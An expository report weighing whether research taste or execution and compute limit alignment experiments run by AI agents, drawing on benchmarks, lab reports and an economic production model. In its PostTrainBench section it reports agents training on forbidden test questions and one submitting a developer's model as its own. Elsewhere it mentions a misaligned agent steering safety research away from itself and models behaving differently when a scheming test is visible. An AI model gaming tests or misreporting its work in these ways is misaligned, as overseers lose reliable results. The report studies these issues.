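# Does research taste or execution limit alignment experiments run by AI agents?

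## What research taste is, and what it means for it to be the bottleneck

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it consists of experiments in which a researcher trains or prompts a language model under controlled conditions, measures its behaviour, and draws a conclusion about the model or the training method. AI agents (language models that use a computer over many steps with little supervision) can now write the code for many of these experiments and run them at low cost. Researchers disagree about which part of the work still limits the rest.

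The disagreement starts from a division of the work into execution and research taste. *Execution* is implementing, debugging and running an experiment that somebody has already specified. *Research taste* is judging which problems matter, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, where no rule gives the answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgment in AI systems, divides the work in almost the same way.

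### The steps of an experiment

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report many experiments that test whether a training method reduces sycophancy or one of nine other faults. They gave much of the work to automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction.

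The first step is choosing the question, which is a matter of taste. Chen and colleagues picked widely studied faults that a deployed model could plausibly show. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but another researcher might prefer a rare fault that nobody has studied and that would do more damage.

Next the question has to be made measurable, which is also mostly a matter of taste. A model can flatter a bad poem, accept a false premise, or drop a correct answer when the user objects, and all of these are called sycophancy. Chen and colleagues chose to study caving to a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. They then needed benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Explicit rules helped them select these. The untrained model had to score below 0.9, so that there was room to improve, and above 0.05, because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks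 the ability. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 items that the scorer could grade. But the team still read about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses for each candidate before accepting it.

Designing the experiment means deciding what to compare, what to keep back and what would count as a side effect. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, a test in which the user holds to a false premise over several turns. They also checked general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, since a training method can cure one fault by making a model worse at everything else. Their score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

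closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. To combine several benchmarks, the team used the geometric mean (for three benchmarks, the cube root of the product) instead of the ordinary average. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 and the geometric mean is zero. Using the geometric mean reflects the view that a method hasn't fixed sycophancy if it fails on one form of it.

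Implementation and running come next, and these are execution. An agent writes the training program, builds the data set, finds the bugs and trains the model, which in this case took about 30 minutes on a single processor. (The agents in this project also invented the training methods, so they were doing part of the design as well.)

Then someone has to say what the result means. In one variation, Chen and colleagues let agents submit a method for sycophancy only if a language model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning method was more novel, and it did at least as well on the benchmarks as the methods from ordinary runs. But it did worse under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. Perhaps the benchmarks miss something that a conversation brings out, or perhaps the audit is noisy; the scores alone aren't enough to tell.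 The capability check needs interpretation too. At the sample sizes used, a model could lose up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass, so a pass rules out a collapse but, as Chen and colleagues point out, does not certify that the model's abilities are unchanged.

The last step, deciding what to do next, is also a matter of taste. The researcher could rerun the audit with more scenarios, read the transcripts, go back to the definition of sycophancy, or drop the topic and choose another.

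Of the seven steps, two are execution and five depend mainly on taste, though this count doesn't show how long each step takes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even tasks that look like pure execution contain many small judgment calls. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret each transcript. Bowkis and colleagues also imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming (covert pursuit of a hidden objective) and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can see the name, it may behave differently, and the experiment would then no longer measure what it was meant to, even though the code runs correctly.

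### What the word "taste" covers

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk that became a standard reference on the subject, Richard Hamming, a mathematician retired from Bell Labs, asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He credited courage and hard work, but a large part of his answer was that most scientists spend their time on problems they themselves don't believe are important. Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a way to attack it, so he excluded time travel, even though it would have enormous consequences.

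By that standard, the choice of a problem depends partly on what the researcher can execute. When agents make implementation easier, the researcher has more feasible problems to choose among. This could increase the need for taste even if taste stayed as hard as before.

Hamming was speaking about *problem selection*, the part of research taste that involves choosing which question is worth studying. The rest is *experimental taste*, which involves designing and interpreting experiments once the question is fixed. Some authors call these strategic and tactical taste. In the sycophancy case, the decision to study sycophancy was problem selection, while the hidden benchmark and the reading of the audit were experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn measure only experimental taste, because they give every participant the same problem. One reason to distinguish the two is that feedback on them arrives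 at different speeds. The flaws in a badly designed experiment may become clear within hours or days, whereas it can take months or years to recognize a badly chosen problem. A model or a person could also be good at one kind of taste and poor at the other.

The *Research Taste* entry on the online forum LessWrong describes taste as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". This report uses the term more broadly. A researcher who suspects a confound, works out on paper what results it would produce, and designs a test for it is exercising taste, though little of this is intuition.

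Research taste can be mistaken, so it is more than preference. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*, a set of prompts for researchers who want to improve their judgment, presupposes this. It includes a question about where one's own research community might be wrong. It also describes a common failure in which researchers start on a problem more by circumstance than by decision, grow attached to it, and then find it hard to leave. It is harder to say what would show that taste was mistaken, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of problem.

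### Problems with a score and problems without one

A research problem is *outcome-gradable* when a score computed from the result measures how good the result is. The term comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on the outcome-gradable problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. This setup stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered". In an invented example, the weak teacher answers 60% of the questions correctly, and the strong student would reach 80% if it trained on the true answers. If the student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's flawed answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, a score of 0.75. An agent can try a method, read the score and try another without waiting for a person to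 judge the result.

Wen and colleagues say that most alignment research today is different. Much of it consists of *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear, checkable criterion of success, so experts have to judge the quality of the work. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, use a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike to place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment is crisp, because experts can verify success and will agree on it. Working out what a paper's findings imply is fuzzy, because reasonable experts may disagree.

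Fuzziness alone is not necessarily a great obstacle. Nobody can write down an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but anyone can tell by looking. Fuzzy tasks are harder to deal with when human judgment on them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks "hard-to-supervise" and include among them steering a whole body of research, which is problem selection on a large scale.

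Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment has more such tasks than other AI research by comparing it with work on capabilities, where a developer trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful, and they can't responsibly find out by letting it try. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models or readings of a model's internal state, and then judge how much the proxy reveals about whether the deployed model will do harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a post that gathers earlier arguments on the point, describes this as a trade-off between how direct the feedback is and how safe it is to get.

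Experiments with a score still require taste, however. The sycophancy experiment had a score, and people still had to decide what it should measure and whether a high value meant what it seemed to mean. A score mostly moves this judgment to whoever builds it, who decides once, in advance, what researchers would otherwise decide case by case. An agent can use a well-built score for hundreds of experiments, but any mistake in the score will affect all of them.

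### Two senses of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed up or improve the research most while the other inputs stay fixed. The input that would speed up the research most may not be the one that would improve it most, and writers on this subject use the word for both. When Chen and colleagues describe work on known alignment failures as bottlenecked by human researcher time, they mean that most of the time goes to a slow loop in which a person proposes a method, runs the experiment and checks that the fix carries over to new cases. Wen and colleagues write that the bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations, and they worry that agents will overfit a poor metric. Their concern is partly time, but largely the step that limits the quality of the result.

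A hypothetical project shows how easy it is to move from the first sense to the second. The project takes 100 days: 60 of implementation, 20 of running experiments and 20 of judgment, which covers everything from choosing the question to reading the results. Agents then take over the implementation and do it ten times faster.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 60 days | 6 days |
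| Running | 20 days | 20 days |
| Judgment | 20 days | 20 days |
| Total | 100 days | 46 days |
| Judgment as a share of the total | 20% | 43% |

Judgment's share of the project has risen from a fifth to more than two fifths, though judgment has become no harder. It is also now the better place to look for further savings. Halving the implementation time would originally have saved 30 days, compared with 10 for halving the judgment time, but now it would save only 3, while halving the judgment time would still save 10. Even instant implementation would only bring the project down to 40 days, two and a half times faster than at the start.

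This is a real change, and it probably accounts for some of the feeling among researchers that they now spend their days on judgment. But running the experiments also takes 20 of the 46 days, so the same table could equally be used to argue that the bottleneck is experimental compute, the processor time available for running experiments. The table also keeps judgment at 20 days, when it could take less time or more. A researcher who can run both of two experiments with little effort no longer has to deliberate over which to run, but will then have two sets of results to interpret.

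The table doesn't measure the quality of the work. Suppose the 46-day project were done twice, both times on sycophancy and with the same schedule. In the first version, the measure of sycophancy is sound and the conclusions are careful, but the team had only enough compute to test a very small model, so nobody knows whether the result holds for larger ones. More compute would improve this project a lot, while better judgment would add little. In the second version, the measure rewards any disagreement with the user, so the training produces a model that contradicts people who are right. Faster code or more compute wouldn't fix this. Choosing that measure may have taken only an afternoon, yet it ruined the project, so the number of days a step takes can be a poor guide to how much it matters.

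To test whether taste limits quality, one would change the person or model choosing the experiments and keep the problem, compute and programmer the same. If the results improve a great deal, taste was limiting them. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark roughly follows this plan. The participant, human or AI, only proposes experiments and interprets the reports, while the same AI coding agent implements every experiment. Every participant receives the same problem, so the benchmark tests experimental taste but not problem selection. A comparable test of problem selection would have to let participants choose different problems and then wait to see which had been worth working on.

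## The case that judgment is now the scarce input

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that writing the code for an experiment, running it and producing the result "now costs almost nothing in human time". The report, *When AI builds itself*, describes how much of its AI development the company had handed to its model Claude. The experiments still use compute. People are better than Claude, at least for now, at choosing which problems matter, judging which results to trust and recognizing when an approach has reached a dead end, which together are close to a definition of research taste. Anthropic was describing AI development in general, but a more detailed version of the claim, specific to alignment, had appeared three months earlier.

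### Africa's argument

David Demitri Africa (2026) wrote *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* for his own team, whose main job is to judge which directions in alignment research deserve effort. He names five properties that affect how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily people can check the output, how clearly they can specify the task, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to go together, so he sorts research into four categories.

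| Category | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Agents could do the empirical part by mid-2027 if recent trends hold |
| C. Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI help makes people perhaps twice as productive, with no larger jump within 18 months |
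| D. Strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should work on | The last category that AI takes over |

Category A is execution. B is largely experimental taste, while C and D contain most of problem selection. (Deceptive alignment is the case in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different aim later.)

Africa thinks AI is already taking over category A, and that B will be easier in machine learning than in theoretical work, because agents can run so many experiments that brute force partly replaces intuition. He expects much slower progress in C. One of his examples is the "persona" of a language model, the character it seems to adopt. A persona could be a state that the model's behaviour keeps returning to, a hidden variable behind many separate behaviours, or a cluster of similar patterns in the model's internal activity. An agent can suggest twenty definitions,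 but somebody has to decide which one captures what researchers were worried about, and Africa doesn't expect AI to take over that decision soon. In three of the five research agendas he considered, the researchers explicitly said that they had not found the right precise questions.

If execution becomes easy but formalization doesn't, each good question leads to more finished research, and people who can supply good questions become more valuable. In Africa's words, "the returns to senior researchers with good taste and direction-setting ability increase sharply".

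He therefore wants the field to stop paying for implementation capacity and to spend heavily on researchers with good taste and on infrastructure that lets each of them direct more work. He thinks grants should go to categories B and C, and that his own team should concentrate on C and D while building tools to offload A. But he has low confidence in his advice to hire many researchers with good taste.

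This argument rests on Africa's prediction that AI will not substantially automate research taste or alignment-specific judgment within 18 months (by September 2027). He acknowledges that he has little evidence for it, since he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin" and the evidence on strategic judgment is mostly that nobody has claimed to automate it. He says he could be wrong if a new method for checking claims about alignment made formalization much easier to automate, or if taste turned out to be a kind of search, in which case a machine could try many possibilities to find what feels to a person like an intuitive leap.

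### What has happened since March 2026

The forecast about execution looks right so far, at least for small experiments. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (October 2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose cheap follow-up experiments. Separate agents then tried to carry out all 415 proposals, and 412 produced a result that a second machine could reproduce. But only 194 were sound, valuable and new. Most of the others fell short because they repeated earlier work or had little research value. Relatively few failed because of unsound execution.

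Africa's argument predicts this pattern, though Kanke's design helped produce it. Each experiment had to fit within 45 minutes on a single processor, which excludes most work that is hard to execute. The papers weren't about alignment, and language models did the judging.

The forecast about taste isn't due yet, and the early evidence is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction during a real research session. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between each model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

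These figures can't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. The improvement between models is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments. That improvement was in experimental taste, which covers decisions such as how to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Africa's prediction depends much more on whether models can formalize a vague concern or choose a research direction, and the test didn't cover either.

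### Why alignment may depend on taste more than other machine learning

Anthropic also gives a reason to doubt that taste matters so much. It argues that breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, a laboratory could make a lot of progress with only modest taste.

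The argument is weaker for alignment because it relies on researchers seeing what breaks. Many alignment researchers are concerned with systems that don't exist yet, so they have to rely on the proxies that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It can be uncertain whether a finding will carry over. In the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, according to Anthropic. The team could check this because the larger models already existed, but nobody can run the same check on a system that a laboratory will build in five years.

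A team can also run an alignment experiment well and learn nothing that matters. Suppose a team studies personas out of concern that a model might gradually change character over a long conversation. It could define a persona as a cluster of internal activity, map the clusters in short conversations and get a clean result that other teams reproduce. The result would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the model's character drifts. The team might never get a sign of its mistake like the one a capabilities team gets when its model fails to improve.

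Researchers also disagree about what would count as progress, and the importance of taste in alignment depends partly on the answer. Africa describes a dispute over safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks people could verify such a case reasonably well through several independent lines of evidence. Africa accepts that if Carlsmith is right, strategic judgment becomes unimportant, since researchers would mainly have to collect and weigh evidence from categories B and C, but if he is wrong, it is essential.

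These are all differences of degree. Capabilities researchers also use small models to guess how large ones will behave and pursue irrelevant ideas, but they usually find out sooner when they've gone wrong.

### Which alignment work the claim covers

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organization Forethought divides the field into three types of work, which helps show where the claim applies. Empirical research designs and runs experiments, taking as given a notion of what alignment is aiming for. Conceptual research improves the understanding of that aim, including how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, and he compares it to engineering, whereas empirical research is science.

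The claim that judgment is scarce applies best to conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt considers this type harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of what counts as progress. He is much more optimistic about empirical research, where he expects agents to design experiments as well as run them, using largely the same abilities that would automate capabilities research. Such agents would have much of the taste that experiments require, so his position is narrower than the claim that AI lacks research taste.

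His argument depends heavily on where he draws the line between conceptual and empirical work. He counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual, because automating it raises the same difficulties as automating other conceptual work. Researchers today usually do it as part of an empirical project, and he says it is often the hardest part. By his definition, Chen and colleagues did conceptual work in their sycophancy project when they chose the definition and benchmarks, and their agents did empirical work when they searched for a training method.

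Judgment is less clearly the scarce input in direct work, such as auditing training data or monitoring a system while it trains. More agents could read more data without anyone asking a better question, so adding labour should help. But somebody still has to recognize harmful examples that no written rule describes, and Cotton-Barratt suggests producing data that would improve AI systems' taste in such tasks.

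Cotton-Barratt and Africa agree that conceptual work will lag behind, but they respond differently. Africa wants to support the people who are good at it. Cotton-Barratt thinks speeding up the automation of empirical research isn't a priority, because progress in AI capabilities will bring it anyway. He thinks it is more useful to specify better things for the agents to measure. He also favours trying to automate conceptual research, for example by building benchmarks for it, although he warns that this could contribute to dangerous technologies. Trying to automate conceptual research makes sense only if people can fix the shortage of machine judgment.

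### What laboratories delegate

The way laboratories use agents seems to support the claim. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a risk assessment of the agents working inside four frontier laboratories. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. OpenAI likewise states in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities.

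In September 2026, Anthropic released a prototype R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its AI research and development is delegated to AI. The index uses a scale by the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

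The 26% does not measure research taste, because a task counts as led by Claude even when a person chooses the problem, writes the prompt and leaves the rest to Claude. Only AL5 requires the AI to identify the problem, so the index could reach 100% at AL4 without Claude choosing any research questions.

Anthropic also rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Outsiders have little to check such figures against. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

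The index covers all AI research and development, of which alignment is a small part. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven work. The higher share of AI-driven work suggests safety researchers weren't slow to use agents. But compute is a poor guide to effort, as Anthropic cautioned in Raj's report, *AI is now building AI*, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing.

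Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings of METR's separate investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and it heard that AI contributed mainly by assisting people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

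This evidence supports a moderate version of the claim. The pace of capabilities research roughly doubled while people still controlled its direction, so human judgment can't have been holding it to its old speed. Judgment could still become the next limit, as in the hypothetical 100-day project. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that assessment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about work where taste should matter most.

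### Authority and ability

Even if every laboratory has people set its research agenda, that wouldn't show that models choose badly. Whoever sets the agenda and budget controls what an organization does and has to answer for it. A laboratory might think highly of a model's judgment and still refuse to give it that control, because nobody can yet verify what the model is aiming at. Alignment adds a further risk, since a misaligned agent that chose the safety questions could steer researchers away from the ones that would expose it. People would therefore probably keep this power whether or not models have taste. METR's assessment of the four laboratories was about risk, so it was natural to look at whether agents hold this power, but the finding doesn't show what they would have chosen.

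Letting agents choose when they don't need permission to decide separates their ability from their authority. Kanke's agents ranked their own proposals knowing that all of them would run, and there was no evidence that their first choices were better than the experiments they had written first. This is more direct evidence of weak judgment than who makes the decisions in a laboratory, although it comes from small experiments outside alignment.

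A shortage of senior researchers is also weak evidence about models' judgment. Africa reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw a lack of taste about what to pursue as the primary bottleneck in alignment, but he was describing the field as a whole. Hamming saw a similar shortage among scientists long before language models existed. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The comparison is suggestive, but people may need years to tell whether a research problem was worth choosing, while they can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right.

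Africa's funding advice also has a practical problem. Anthropic says its employees typically start with tasks someone else has specified, later receive a goal and design the approach, and at the most senior level decide which problems are worth working on. If people acquire taste as they progress, a field that stops paying for implementation may have fewer senior researchers later. Funders could avoid some of this by paying beginners to direct agents instead of writing the code themselves. Africa already recommends hiring people who are especially good at getting work out of Claude, and some of them could be beginners.

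## The case that execution and compute still hold experiments back

Africa's advice to stop paying for implementation assumes that agents can implement experiments reliably and that researchers have enough compute to run them. But agents may still get the implementation wrong, the experiments that matter may cost too much, and researchers may not have access to the models they want to study. Better agents would fix faulty implementation and money would buy compute, but access depends on the model owner's permission.

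### Where agents still fail

OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of their own, and the agents' success rate had generally risen since January. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours.

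That figure could support either side, because OpenAI doesn't report what the interventions were for. Researchers may have stepped in because an agent had misread an error message, which is a failure of execution, or because it was comparing the wrong two models, which is a failure of taste. OpenAI does give some hints. It describes the help as "steering", and it says agents are so good at troubleshooting research infrastructure that one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. High-level planning also made up very little of what the agents wrote, so people presumably did most of it themselves.

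These hints are weak evidence that people mostly helped with direction. An agent can be good at repairing infrastructure and still write faulty analysis code. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, where bugs may have been more common, and it counts a task with one brief correction the same as a task with twenty. OpenAI already uses an automated classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded. If it used one to sort the interventions into bug fixes, changes of direction and everything else, it could come much closer to settling what people mostly helped with.

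*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, an undated post, describes more specific failures by models asked to reproduce an old workshop paper by the post's author. In the paper, a program of about 500 lines evolves three-dimensional shapes, keeping those that best match a word such as "elephant" according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. The models could work from a link to the paper and debug in the background. But they had trouble downloading and using CLIP, followed wrong explanations for bugs, made false assumptions to get around a failure, and were bad at judging the finished shapes.

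The author hadn't seen a model come up with a simple, neat idea like the one in the paper either, but thought that this "may not matter significantly" for automated research, without arguing for that view. The author predicts that the other problems will be solved within the year, so even someone who doubts that taste matters much expects execution to be only a temporary limit. The false assumptions seem the most worrying for alignment research, because an agent that gets past a failure by making one can end up with a program that runs but produces a meaningless number.

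*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents carry out a longer project. Each agent was given one benchmark to improve and a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI processor, and had to find its own data and write the training code from scratch. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before the agents' training, and the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%.

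The comparison with the developers is unequal because their training takes thousands of processor hours and aims at a generally useful model, while the agents had ten hours and a single target. On one narrow target, calling software functions correctly, an agent raised a small Google model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Still, the run records show many ordinary failures. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training on about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training done. It then started again with 20,000 examples. Other agents typically stopped after two or three hours, although they had ten. Some trained on the test questions, which the rules forbade, and one gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model as its own.

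Poor execution explains only some of these failures, because the agents also chose the data and the training method. Almost all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The low scores therefore reflect some mixture of poor implementation, giving up early and limited experimental taste.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four base models, on which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%. The untrained model scored 4.5% and the official version 44.8%, so the agent closed 79% of the gap. The best agent in March closed 36%, although that figure is an average over all four models. The newer agent beat the official version at function calling, but at creative writing it scored 14% and the official version scored 49%.

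The software around the model is also part of the difficulty. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that have since raised scores by giving the agent a more structured workflow. One has explicit steps for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. Engineers can make improvements like these without waiting for a better model.

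Execution is probably still a limit for long or intricate experiments, and much less of one for short experiments with a standard design. Kanke's agents completed nearly all of their experiments, but each experiment had to fit into 45 minutes. METR (2026) finds that agents do better than people when the budget is small and worse when it is large, because the returns to spending more on agents diminish faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging.

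### The price of an experiment

Rank and colleagues put the price of renting an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. The table applies that price to experiments of different sizes. In the last row, a hypothetical experiment on a production-scale model uses 1,000 processors for a week.

| Experiment | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-minute training run, as in the sycophancy project | 0.5 | $1.25 to $1.50 |
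| One full run of PostTrainBench | 10 | $25 to $30 |
| A developer's post-training of a small model, taken as 5,000 hours | 5,000 | $12,500 to $15,000 |
| Hypothetical production-scale experiment | 168,000 | $420,000 to $504,000 |

A careful researcher would run the experiment with and without the change under study, perhaps three times each. Those six runs cost $150 to $180 at the scale of PostTrainBench, which a student could pay, but $2.5 million to $3 million at the hypothetical production scale. Using agents doesn't reduce this compute cost. In the Claude Opus 4.5 run that began with too many examples, the agent cost $4.62, while more than nine hours of processor time would have cost $23 to $28.

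The cost of large experiments is harder to find out, and Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their spending on them. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. This shows that experiments use a lot of compute, but not that researchers are short of it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* gives more direct evidence of a shortage, from interviews with AI researchers. When asked about a future with abundant AI labour, most of them named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on progress. One said that compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of experiments.

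They were talking about capabilities research, but many alignment experiments are much smaller. Safety work gets a small share of Anthropic's compute, which could mean that safety experiments don't need much compute or that the company gives them too little of it.

A small experiment is a good substitute for a large one only if its result still holds at the larger size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of pretraining which found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Researchers who worked only with small models would have underestimated some of those improvements. They could also overestimate a method. For example, the training method found by Wen and colleagues' agents did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

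### How far labour can replace compute

If agents supply ten times as much research labour and the compute stays the same, how much more research gets done? Economists often approach questions like this with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

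F = [γ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour by people or agents. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ percent.

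When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). As σ approaches 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

Take γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, and measure both inputs so that K = L = 1 at the start. The formula then simplifies to

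F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

and F starts at 1. Now agents raise L to 10 while K stays at 1. F becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82, so ten times the labour doesn't even double the research effort. A hundred times the labour would give 1.98, and no amount of it could take F above 2.

Progress may rise even less than effort. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may do the same work, and the second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising F to a power of at most 1. If the power is 0.5, the pace of progress in the example rises by only 35%.

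These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on σ. The next table keeps γ at 0.5 and leaves out the penalty for duplicated work.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* where the maximum speed-up is about 30 times. Compute is a bottleneck in that case too, but progress can accelerate a lot before compute stops it from accelerating further. Anyone who says that labour and compute are complements therefore also has to say how strongly, because that affects how large the speed-up can be.

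Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the staff and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies increased their compute per employee by enough to suggest that compute and staff are good substitutes. This gave the estimate of 2.58 in the last row of the table.

But the largest models grew too, so an experiment on a model close to the latest became more expensive even as a unit of compute became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, their estimate fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the top row of the table, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

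The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data don't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In their second version, this assumption is nearly the same as assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change.

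Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using agents as the labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomized compute budgets.

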